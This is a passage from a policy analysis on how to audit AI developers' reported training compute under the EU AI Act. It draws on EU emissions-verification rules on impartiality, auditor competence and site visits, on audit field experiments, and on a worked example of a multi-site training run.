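An accreditation body has to judge whether a verifier is impartial as well as competent. Most of the rules on impartiality are in Article 43 of the European Commission's 2018 regulation on verification. They cover a verifier's owners, staff and other work in detail, but they let the operator choose and pay the verifier.

### What Article 43 forbids

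The article does not explain the purpose of each rule, but the threats are fairly easy to infer.

| Rule | Threat |
|---|---|
| A verifier may not be an operator, own one or belong to one. It may not share management, staff, finances, contracts or marketing with a client. | The verifier would gain from the client's savings or answer to the same managers |
| It must be independent of bodies that trade emission allowances | A trader could profit from influencing the reported totals |
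| It may not verify a report if it helped to write the monitoring plan or the report, or to build or maintain the reporting system | It would be checking its own work |
| It may not outsource the signing of the contract, the independent review or the issuing of the report | An outside firm could take the main decisions under the verifier's name |
| If it verified the same client the year before, it must consider the risk to its impartiality and reduce it | Familiarity makes people less critical |
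| A lead auditor who has verified an installation for five consecutive years must stay away for three. For an aircraft operator, the break comes after six yearly verifications. | The auditor may become friendly with the managers or stop looking for new problems |

The rule on consulting also covers firms with close links to the verifier. If a consultant wrote the glassworks' monitoring plan, a verifier with the same owner as the consultant could not audit the glassworks, nor could a verifier that paid the consultant a commission for finding it clients.

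An independent reviewer checks the whole file before the verifier issues its report. The reviewer must be as qualified as a lead auditor and may not belong to the team. Verifiers may use freelancers but must take full responsibility for the work, and each freelancer must confirm in writing that they have no conflict of interest.

A 2020 amendment introduced the five-year limit, which counts only verifications since 1 January 2021. The first lead auditors to reach it would have had to step aside in 2026, so it is too early to know whether the limit makes verification stricter. It should at least be easy to enforce using records like the one described in European Accreditation's *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers*, in which a verifier listed its lead auditors' assignments for its accreditation body.

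The limit applies to the lead auditor, not the firm, so the glassworks could keep the same firm for 20 years. Each new lead auditor would be a colleague of the last one, and their employer would still hope to keep the client.

Article 43 does not limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one operator, set a waiting period for auditors who used to work for the operator, or stop an operator from replacing a verifier that finds too many problems. Another part of the regulation makes such a replacement a little harder to hide, at least for fuel suppliers, which the regulation now also covers. A supplier that changes verifiers must give the new one the previous year's verification report.

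### What happened in Gujarat when companies could not choose their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company cannot choose or directly pay its auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator.

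This system had strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a stricter rule than the EU's, which rotates only individual auditors. But plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

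The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
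4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The more accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system, where auditors were not expecting it. The table compares the two groups. "Dust" refers to particles in chimney gases, and "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

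| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

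Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of this, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

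Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and higher fee, and the back-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence that the bonuses worked. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked by themselves. After an unexpected back-check at a plant under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately at other such plants.

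Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and accept a bribe as well. They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and bring benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

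The 29% is not an estimate for the EU's verifiers, whose accreditation bodies watch them at work every year, while Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review. Still, Gujarat had both certificates and rotation, so the experiment is a warning against relying on them. The false readings also clustered just below a legal limit, and a developer with a total slightly above 10^25 FLOP would have the same kind of incentive to report a figure just below that threshold.

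### Leniency in better-run audits

The effects are much smaller in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out all the audits, usually for multinational companies that wanted to know how their suppliers treated workers. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, and adjusted for factors such as the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits.

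Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member added about 0.14 violations. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Unannounced visits made no clear difference.

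Nobody repeated these audits, so Short and colleagues could not check whether the stricter teams were right. They also did not randomly assign who paid. Every audit came from the same firm, so the small effect of payment may be misleading. The effect could have been much larger if suppliers had been able to pick the most lenient firm on the market. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, and their results support this, but a 4% effect suggests that rotation can help only modestly.

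Carbon offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions elsewhere, are a less encouraging case. The projects that sell them hire accredited auditors, including SGS and Bureau Veritas, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of issued credits might not represent real reductions. They also examined 95 projects that earlier studies had found to have greatly overstated their reductions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the auditors still active with Verra, the largest offset registry, had approved at least one of these projects.

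That makes it hard to blame a few bad firms. Giles argues that an auditor who depends on developers for work may interpret evidence in their favour without meaning to. But an auditor with hundreds of projects could easily have approved one of the 95, and the rules for calculating offsets may be as much at fault as the auditors. An offset depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the project, whereas a compute auditor would judge what a developer's chips did. That leaves less room for wishful thinking, though decisions about what to count would still leave some.

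### Auditors with shares in AI companies

Many of the people who understand large training runs own shares in an AI company or have worked for one, a conflict of interest that emissions verifiers rarely face. Article 43 bars verifiers from using anyone with an actual or potential conflict of interest. Applying this rule strictly to compute auditing could exclude much of the available expertise.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose different rules for different roles:

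- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit, and should disclose indirect interests.
- Other members of the team may own shares but must disclose them.
- People who move between developers and audit firms, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period.
- If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees of a developer could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it.

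They also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests. Some details remain unsettled, such as how to treat the small stakes in AI companies that many people own through index funds, or shares in a private company that former employees may be unable to sell at short notice.

The exception for technical specialists is riskier in a compute audit than in a broad safety audit. A former employee might handle only one of many parts of a safety audit, but in a compute audit their narrow technical task could be to decide which training jobs count towards the total, and that decision might determine the result. A former engineer with €2 million in the company's shares would lose €20,000 if an adverse finding reduced their value by 1%.

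Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. For compute audits, it would also be sensible to let people who own shares in the developer explain how its systems work but not decide what to count. The same rule should apply to people who own shares in a competitor, since their stake could make them too harsh as auditors.

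Cooling-off periods also matter because a developer that cannot choose or pay its auditor can still offer the auditor a job. Given what developers pay their staff, the prospect of an offer could be worth more to the auditor than any audit fee. Random assignment and a central pool would not remove this incentive.

### A firm with four clients

An auditor's employer may also depend on one client for much of its income. In other professions, a client typically counts as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that these limits may be too low for AI auditors, who have few possible clients.

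Suppose a firm audits compute reports for four developers, each of which pays €300,000 a year. The firm earns €1.2 million, and each client provides 25% of it. By comparison, one installation accounts for about 1% of the average emissions verifier's caseload, although some operators own several. To bring each developer's share down to s, the firm would need other income X such that:

300,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + X) = s

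To meet a 15% limit, the firm would need €800,000 in other income (X). To meet a 10% limit, it would need €1.8 million, which is more than it earns from compute audits. If one developer paid half of the €1.2 million, the firm would need €2.8 million in other income to meet the 15% limit. A firm that did only compute audits would need ten clients paying equal fees to meet the 10% limit, and there might not be ten developers for it to audit.

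A large accounting firm would easily pass either test, but the partner in charge of its compute audits might depend on those four clients as much as the small firm does. The accounting firm might also hope to sell them tax advice or consulting, services that Brundage and colleagues want strictly separated from audits. A fee limit alone would therefore favour large firms without necessarily making individual auditors more independent.

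The rotation rule would need adapting too. The EU's limit for installations counts consecutive years, but training runs are irregular. If a developer again had a 50% chance of a reportable run each year, the chance of an audit in every year of a given five-year period would be about 3% (0.5^5). The same lead auditor could therefore stay with a developer for a decade or more without reaching the limit. The rule for aircraft operators is a better model because it counts six verifications and does not say they must be consecutive.

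If every developer did need an audit each year, the firm with four clients could comply with five-year rotation by employing two lead auditors. Each would take two clients for five years, and then they would swap. After another five years they could swap back, since the required break is only three years. But if either auditor had shares in a client or had recently worked there, the firm would need a third. Rotation would also give more people access to secrets, since after the first swap both lead auditors would have seen the training records of all four competing developers.

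Forcing developers to change audit firms would address a firm's interest in keeping a client, which rotating the firm's staff does not. But in a market with three qualified firms, a developer that had to leave one could choose only between the other two, and either might have a conflict of interest. The new firm would also have to learn how the developer's cluster and records work, perhaps for a single audit.

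### Who should choose and pay a compute auditor

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from direct payment by the audited company, and called for progress by the end of 2026. They list several alternatives but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. One is payment by insurers, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That seems more useful for safety audits than for compute audits, because an insurer has little reason to care whether a compute total falls just above or below a legal threshold.

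The AI Office could assign an auditor to each developer, perhaps from the pool of accredited experts that Stein and colleagues suggest. This would remove auditors' incentive to be lenient, but it would also give the Office a lot of power. It could send its toughest auditor to a company it was already in dispute with, and auditors who wanted more assignments might try to please it. Random selection would help, but perhaps not much in a small market. If there were four firms, and one had a conflict of interest and another had reached its rotation limit, only two would be left to choose from.

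Developers would also worry about giving confidential records to a firm they did not choose. They could have the right to object to an assignment for a stated reason, such as the firm's work for a competitor. An assignment could cover several audits to give the auditor time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work like this.

A levy on developers could pay for the audits through a common pool, regardless of who chose the auditors. Thirty audits a year at €300,000 each would cost a modest €9 million, and repeating six of them would add €1.8 million. A levy based on reported compute would give developers another reason to understate it, and a charge for crossing the threshold would give them more reason to stay just below it. A levy based on revenue would avoid both problems.

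The objection to a levy is that it removes only part of the conflict. If developers could still choose their auditors, audit firms would still compete for their business and could do so by being lenient. The pool's managers would also have to set the fee, and if they set it too low, auditors would cut corners, as they did in Gujarat.

Free choice with disclosure would be the easiest system to introduce. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, as emissions operators do, but would have to publish the fee, its share of the auditor's income, any shareholdings or recent jobs that link developer and auditor, and the reason for any change of auditor. The evaluation standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, already requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Developers could choose auditors they trusted with their secrets,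 and the AI Office would not have to run an appointment system.

But disclosure does not change what an auditor stands to lose by finding an error, so it works only if someone acts on the information. For training compute, that would have to be the AI Office, which could order a second audit whenever a developer changed auditors after a dispute or reported a total just below the threshold.

The evidence is strongest for combining assigned auditors, a fixed fee from a common pool and surprise rechecks, because that is close to what worked in Gujarat. With a few dozen audits a year, the AI Office could probably manage all three. If lawmakers let developers choose their auditors, the rechecks would be the most important part to keep, because without them nobody would know how lenient the chosen auditors were. Bonuses for accuracy would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a recheck gave a number to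 compare with the auditor's, but two competent compute auditors might reach different totals, so a bonus could reward the first auditor for guessing the second's opinion.

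## What auditors must know

An auditor with nothing to gain from leniency can still miss an error because they lack the right knowledge. To reduce this risk, Articles 35 to 40 of the European Commission's 2018 regulation on verification limit verifiers to the kinds of plant they understand and set out what each member of a verification team must know. The articles do not specify how people should acquire that knowledge.

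### Activity groups

Annex I of the regulation lists the 16 activity groups for which a verifier can be accredited. Oil refining, aviation and the underground storage of carbon dioxide each have their own group. Pulp and paper mills share one.

Most of the groups are based on industry, probably because plants in the same industry usually have similar meters, chemistry and records. Some are based instead on how difficult the evidence is. Group 1a covers plants that burn only standard commercial fuels, and small and medium-sized plants that burn natural gas. Group 1b covers plants that burn any fuel, including mixed wastes whose carbon content may need laboratory analysis. Group 98 covers the data that operators in any industry submit to obtain free allowances.

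### Four roles and their requirements

The verifier must write its own general competence criteria for everyone who works on verifications, and specific criteria for each role in each activity group. A firm with three groups and four roles could need 12 sets of specific criteria. The table gives the regulation's minimum requirements for each role.

| Role | Required knowledge and skills |
|---|---|
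| Auditor | The EU and national rules on emissions reporting; data auditing, including materiality, risk analysis, sampling and IT systems; how plants in the activity group monitor and report emissions |
| Lead auditor | Everything an auditor needs, plus a demonstrated ability to lead a team and take responsibility for its work |
| Independent reviewer | Everything a lead auditor needs, plus the ability to check data trails and challenge missing or contradictory information |
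| Technical expert | Detailed knowledge of a particular subject, and enough understanding of the rules and of data auditing to apply it |

A team can consist of one person who meets all the requirements for a lead auditor, understands the plant's monitoring methods and speaks the necessary language. Larger teams can divide the technical knowledge among their members. A technical expert works under the direction of the lead auditor or the independent reviewer, who remains fully responsible for the result. A reviewer who cannot judge an issue must ask for an expert's help.

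The verifier must also keep checking that its staff are competent. A qualified evaluator must observe auditors on site, in addition to any witnessing by the accreditation body. If an auditor at the glassworks did not know how to test the limestone figures, the verifier would have to arrange training or supervised work, then monitor the auditor until they could do it.

### Competence without a required degree or examination

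The regulation defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills, and each verifier decides how its staff should demonstrate it. Articles 35 to 40 do not require a degree, a professional title or an examination. A chemist, an accountant and a former furnace manager could all qualify to audit the glassworks if they showed the required knowledge and experience.

This flexibility suits work that varies so much between activities. A degree in chemical engineering does not show that someone can trace a gas reading from the meter to the final spreadsheet, and watching them do it is a better test. A degree requirement would also exclude people who learned the work in a plant, and an exam syllabus could lag behind changes in monitoring methods.

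The weakness is that firms set the standard for their own staff. A verifier short of staff before the March deadline has a reason to declare a trainee competent, and the articles set no minimum number of years or audits. The accreditation body assesses each firm's criteria, but two firms could still require quite different things of their lead auditors. A common exam would set a minimum that no firm could lower. Short and colleagues' study of factory audits provides some support for formal training, since teams with better-trained members reported more violations, though the difference was small.

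The case for a common test is stronger for compute than for emissions. An emissions verifier may be able to watch a new auditor at many sites in a year, whereas a compute audit firm might have only three audits. Hardly anyone has audited compute reports, so it would also be hard to require that experience. Experience of running a large cluster could count instead, if the person also passed a practical test. The artificial training records that an accreditation body could use to test audit firms would also work for testing individuals.

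### What a compute audit team should know

Nobody appears to have written competence criteria for compute auditors. The following list is a proposal, based on the emissions rules and on the European Commission's guidelines for AI developers. General skills such as sampling and risk analysis would carry over from emissions work. In addition, a compute audit team should understand:

- Chips and their real speed. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. A developer that combined the utilisation rate for 8-bit work with the chip's 16-bit peak speed would report half the true total.
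- Schedulers and logs. A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips. Its logs show when a job ran and on how many chips, but the job's name may not reveal its purpose. After a hardware failure, training usually restarts from the last saved copy, so the same steps may appear twice.
- Cloud billing. Customers often pay for reserved chips even when these are idle. An invoice may therefore show how many chip-hours were available for a run, but not how many the run used.
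- Distributed training. Developers split a large model and its data across thousands of chips. An auditor has to know whether a log describes the whole model or only one part of it.
- Token counts. What matters is how many tokens the model processed, including repeats. One model in the Commission's examples trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the dataset would understate the compute 164-fold.
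- The rules on which computation counts.

The team also needs enough experience to know which discrepancies are normal. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware-based and parameter-based results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An auditor who treated every gap of this size as suspicious would accuse many honest developers, but ignoring such gaps could let an omitted training stage go unnoticed.

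### Which computation counts

The counting rules probably require the most judgement. The table's second column summarises the European Commission's guidelines for models that may pose systemic risk, and the third is an inference about what an auditor would have to establish. "Weights" are the values a model learns in training. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of a "parent" model.

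| Computation | Commission's rule | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before release | Counts | Do the logs include every later stage of training? |
| Generating training data that are not public | Counts, even for rejected samples | How much did the developer generate, as opposed to keep? |
| Generating publicly accessible training data | Does not count | Could outsiders really obtain the data? |
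| Training models whose weights went into the final model | Counts | Where did each set of weights come from? |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Does not count | Did the new model take only the parent's outputs, or its weights as well? |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Which jobs trained the scoring model and which trained the main one? |
| Repeating operations to save memory | Does not count | Does the utilisation rate include the repeats? |

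If the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and repeat the whole forward pass later, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual six. A measured utilisation of 40% then corresponds to 30% under the Commission's rule, because the rule doesn't count the two repeated operations. An auditor who didn't know which kind of utilisation the developer had recorded could get the total wrong by a third.

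When a developer merges models, an auditor must add together the compute used to train each one. If a developer trained two models separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averaged their weights, the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The averaging itself would take almost no computation and might leave little trace in the logs. Erben and colleagues point out that a merged model's capabilities do not increase in proportion to its compute. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but an auditor would still have to apply it.

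For a distilled model, auditors must distinguish training the parent, which does not count, from running it. Running the parent to produce training data that are not public appears to count as data generation. An auditor who excluded every job labelled with the parent's name could therefore undercount the compute.

When one company fine-tunes another's model, auditors must know which of them has to report the fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 10^25 FLOP. The modifier may not know the original total, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for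 this case. An auditor would have to check that the modifier had no way to estimate the total before accepting a fallback.

### Scopes based on evidence

It would make more sense to divide the scopes for compute auditors by the kind of evidence an auditor has to test than by industry or type of model. Most emissions scopes follow industries, but that would put every training run in the same scope. Dividing by type of model would not help much, because image generators and language models that train on rented chips leave similar invoices and logs. The four scopes below are a proposal.

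| Proposed scope | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | Invoices and the cloud company's usage records | Separating training from idle time and other jobs |
| Owned clusters | Purchase records, scheduler logs and utilisation records | No outside company bills for chip-hours |
| Reinforcement learning | Logs of the jobs that generated and scored the model's attempts | Much of the computation takes place outside the training steps |
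| Unusual hardware | Chip specifications and speed tests | The developer may have designed the chip and be the main source of information about it |

Reinforcement learning might need its own scope because generating the training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. An auditor who counted only the training steps would have missed more than 99% of the total. The imbalance may be much smaller in a language model, but the auditor would still have to look for jobs that generate training data.

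The EU's carbon border levy is a recent precedent for adding new scopes. It charges importers for emissions from making goods such as steel and cement abroad, and it also uses accredited verifiers. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2025) match nine of the levy's 11 activity groups to existing emissions groups. The other two, imported electricity and indirect emissions from generating the electricity a factory uses, are new.

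Narrow scopes would be risky for auditors with few clients, but nesting the scopes would reduce that risk. An auditor accredited for owned clusters could also cover rented ones after showing that they understood cloud billing, much as group 1b includes the simpler fuels in group 1a. Leading developers already rely so heavily on reinforcement learning that nearly every audit might soon require a separate scope for it. If so, reinforcement learning should become part of the basic requirements.

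### A run across two data centres

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, for 60 days. The developer uses 4,000 of its own chips in one data centre and 2,000 rented chips in another. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The developer reports 35% utilisation at its own site and 25% at the other. Before the run, it used the rented chips for 20 days to generate private training examples, also at 25% utilisation, and kept one in ten.

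| Work | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training on the developer's own chips | 7.26 |
| Training on rented chips | 2.59 |
| Generating training examples | 0.86 |
| Total | 10.71 |

The developer counts only the examples it kept. This reduces the last item to 0.09 and the total to 9.94 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Following the division of roles in the emissions rules, a team might check the report as follows:

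- One auditor examines the developer's own cluster. The purchase records and scheduler logs should show 4,000 chips in use for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. This auditor also tests the 35% utilisation rate against a sample of the original measurements.
- Another auditor compares the rented chips' logs with the cloud invoices. The run and the data generation together account for 3.84 million chip-hours. If the invoices showed 4.2 million, the developer would have to explain the other 360,000.
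- A technical expert in distributed training judges whether 25% is plausible at the rented site. Chips that wait for results from another data centre are often idle, but so large a difference between the sites needs an explanation. At 35%, the rented chips would have added another 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to put even the developer's own total above the threshold.
- The same expert checks the token count. By the parameter-based formula, the reported training corresponds to about 8.2 trillion tokens. If the rented chips had run at 35%, the model would have processed about 9.1 trillion.
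- The lead auditor decides which jobs count. The expert can explain how the developer generated its examples, but the lead auditor has to apply the rule on rejected ones.
- The independent reviewer traces the figures from the logs to the final total. A 20-day job that accounts for 960,000 billed chip-hours, but appears in the report at a tenth of its size, should attract attention.

In this case, the report would be wrong even if the chip-hours, utilisation rates and token count were all correct, because the developer misread the counting rules. An audit team might miss the error unless it includes both people who know the rules and engineers who can find the job in the logs.

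The team has four members plus the reviewer. A smaller firm could manage with fewer if one person understood both clusters and cloud billing. The emissions rules would allow one person to do everything except the independent review, but few people are likely to have all the necessary skills.

### Existing credentials in AI auditing

ISACA's credential for IT auditors who examine AI is called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions on three subjects. AI governance and risk account for 33% of the exam, AI operations for 46%, and audit tools and techniques for 21%.

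Much of ISACA's syllabus overlaps with the data-auditing skills that the emissions rules require, such as planning an audit, sampling, collecting evidence and analysing data. The syllabus also covers how organisations develop and change AI systems. But neither its three subjects nor the 23 tasks on ISACA's list include chip speeds, schedulers, cloud invoices or counting operations, so a candidate could presumably pass without knowing what a FLOP is.

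The entry requirements also favour auditors over engineers. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates must already hold ISACA's general qualification for IT auditors or one of several accounting and internal audit qualifications. Those who qualify through the second route must also work mainly in IT auditing or advice. An engineer who had run a cluster of 20,000 chips for years would have to earn one of these qualifications first.

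Holders must complete ten hours of training in AI each year. They renew the credential every three years through continuing education, without having to retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification* page. Ten hours may be enough to follow changes in AI governance, but it seems too little for someone who has to interpret the logs of a new training method.

BABL AI's credential in algorithm auditing and the International Association of Privacy Professionals' credential in AI governance also address broader questions than measuring compute. A scheme for compute auditors could accept the AAIA, or experience as an emissions verifier, as evidence of general auditing skills, and test knowledge of compute separately. It should also let engineers demonstrate auditing skills without first qualifying as accountants or IT auditors, because requiring those qualifications would turn away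 some of the people who best understand the evidence.

### Keeping up with new training methods

Competence criteria for auditing training compute would quickly become outdated. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all later training took about 20% of the total. An auditor who had learned on models like Llama might have considered later training too small to examine closely. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably would not have predicted the change a year earlier.

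Official rules tend to change more slowly. The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, as Bertuzzi pointed out. The European Commission says its list of excluded computation may change as technology develops. It plans to review its guidelines when necessary but has set no regular date for reviews.

One solution would be to keep the legal requirement general and update the details every year. The law could require that an audit team can reconstruct a training run's total compute from its records. The AI Office would then publish a yearly list of training methods that auditors must understand, and each audit firm would revise its own criteria to match. New artificial training records containing errors typical of the latest methods would test whether the firm's staff had kept up.

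Firms should also check their staff's knowledge before each audit. The carbon border levy requires verifiers to monitor staff performance at least once a year, whereas the emissions trading rules require this only "regularly". Training runs are irregular, so even a yearly check could come at the wrong time. The emissions trading rules already require a verifier to confirm that it can assemble a competent team before it signs a contract. An AI developer would have to disclose which training methods it had used before signing, so that the firm could bring in an expert or decline the work.

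Auditors will still meet methods that are not on any list. In such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Under the Commission's guidelines, an auditor would also need to ask whether the computation generated training data that are not public.

Two competent auditors could still answer these questions differently. They could refer difficult cases to the AI Office, which would publish its decisions without naming the developer. However, competitors might learn from a decision that a new method exists. The Office could delay publication or describe the method in general terms, but either would leave other auditors with less guidance.

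The rules can also change during a training run. A developer might plan a model to stay below the threshold, and the AI Office might then decide halfway through training that another part of the computation counts. Auditors would need to know which version of the rules to apply. Using the version in force at the start of training would give developers more certainty, but it would also leave a known gap in the rules open for the months a large run usually takes.

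## Site visits and remote checks

Even a well-trained auditor can miss an error if they see only what the company sends them. For this reason, the European Commission's 2018 regulation normally requires verifiers to visit the site, and operators must let them in. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, lawmakers have added exceptions, mainly for companies whose evidence is in databases. Much of the evidence from training runs is also in databases, so a compute auditor might never need to inspect the chips in person.

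### What verifiers do at a plant

Under Article 21 of the regulation, the verifier uses a site visit to assess how the measuring devices and monitoring systems work, interview staff and gather evidence for its opinion. It also checks the installation's boundary and whether the emissions report covers every fuel, material and source of emissions.

At the glassworks, an auditor could compare the gas meter's serial number with the one on its calibration certificate, and ask the furnace operators what they do when the meter fails. The auditor might also notice a diesel generator that is missing from the monitoring plan. An auditor who had only the plan and the gas invoices would have no reason to ask about diesel.

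A site visit cannot settle every question. A verifier touring Nordzucker's sugar factory would have seen the drying equipment, but the tour would not have shown whether it belonged in the emissions report.

The verifier must also consider visiting other places, such as a head office where staff process the data.

### When a verifier may stay away

Under Article 31, a verifier may skip the visit if its risk analysis supports this, it can reach all the relevant data remotely and the plant meets one of the conditions in Article 32. For annual emissions reports, the main cases are:

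- small and medium-sized plants that burn almost nothing but natural gas, measured by meters under legal control (called fiscal meters);
- small and medium-sized plants with one main fuel, simple calculations and a simplified monitoring plan, where fiscal meters or invoices show how much fuel they used;
- unmanned sites that send their readings to another location; and
- remote or inaccessible sites, such as offshore platforms, that do the same.

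The operator must ask the competent authority to approve the decision, unless the plant emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year. The glassworks would not qualify, because it emits carbon dioxide from soda ash and limestone as well as from gas.

Some visits are compulsory even for plants that meet these conditions. A verifier must visit when it checks an operator's report for the first time, when it has not visited in the two preceding reporting periods, or when the monitoring plan has changed significantly. An operator that switches to a more lenient verifier therefore cannot avoid a visit that year. The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a short guide for operators, adds that a verifier must visit if the risks turn out higher than expected, even if the authority has agreed to waive the visit.

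### Virtual visits during the pandemic

Reports on 2019 emissions were due on 31 March 2020, just as lockdowns spread across Europe. Several governments asked for more time. On 26 March, the Commission kept the deadlines and pointed to the existing rules on skipping site visits, according to the lawyers Ionescu and Popirtaru (2020), in *Emission trading scheme in the times of COVID-19 lockdown*. They doubted these rules would help much, because many plants did not qualify and the lockdown had also disrupted the authorities that had to approve applications.

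The first lockdowns had little effect on verification, probably because most visits had already taken place. Hissnauer (2020), in *NAB experiences with Virtual Site Visits*, reported for Europe's accreditation bodies that verifiers made almost no virtual visits when checking 2019 emissions. Prendergast (2020), in *CA experience of Virtual Site Visits*, a presentation by Ireland's environmental protection agency, reported that visits there went ahead as normal.

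The next round of verification was a bigger problem, and authorities began to issue guidance. The United Kingdom still followed the EU rules in 2020, and its offshore oil and gas regulator, OPRED, promised a flexible approach in *Regulating Offshore Oil and Gas Installations during the Coronavirus (Covid-19) Outbreak* (2020). In October, the Irish agency issued draft guidance that allowed virtual visits when restrictions ruled out physical ones. If a virtual visit did not meet the guidance's conditions, the agency could reject the report and require a new verification, with a physical visit once restrictions ended. The European Commission also changed the regulation and its guidance on site visits in response to questions about COVID-19, according to its *Main take-aways from the September AV Training Event* (2020).

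Article 34a, added to the regulation in December 2020, allows a virtual visit when "serious, extraordinary and unforeseeable circumstances" outside the operator's control prevent a physical one. The operator must apply to the competent authority and explain how the visit will work and how the verifier will keep the risk of missing an error acceptably low. In a national health emergency that affects many operators, the authority can give general permission instead. A physical visit must follow "without undue delay".

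A virtual visit differs from a waiver because the verifier still has to do everything it would have done at the plant, but by video and remote access to data.

Authorities withdrew their emergency arrangements at different times. By August 2021, the United Kingdom had its own trading system, and OPRED told offshore operators in *United Kingdom Emissions Trading Scheme (UK ETS) offshore site visits by verifiers* (2021) they would need a visit for either their 2021 or their 2022 emissions. Germany's general permission lasted much longer, and operators there did not need individual approval again until the fourth quarter of 2023, according to DEHSt's *European emissions trading* (2023).

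### Routine virtual visits since 2024

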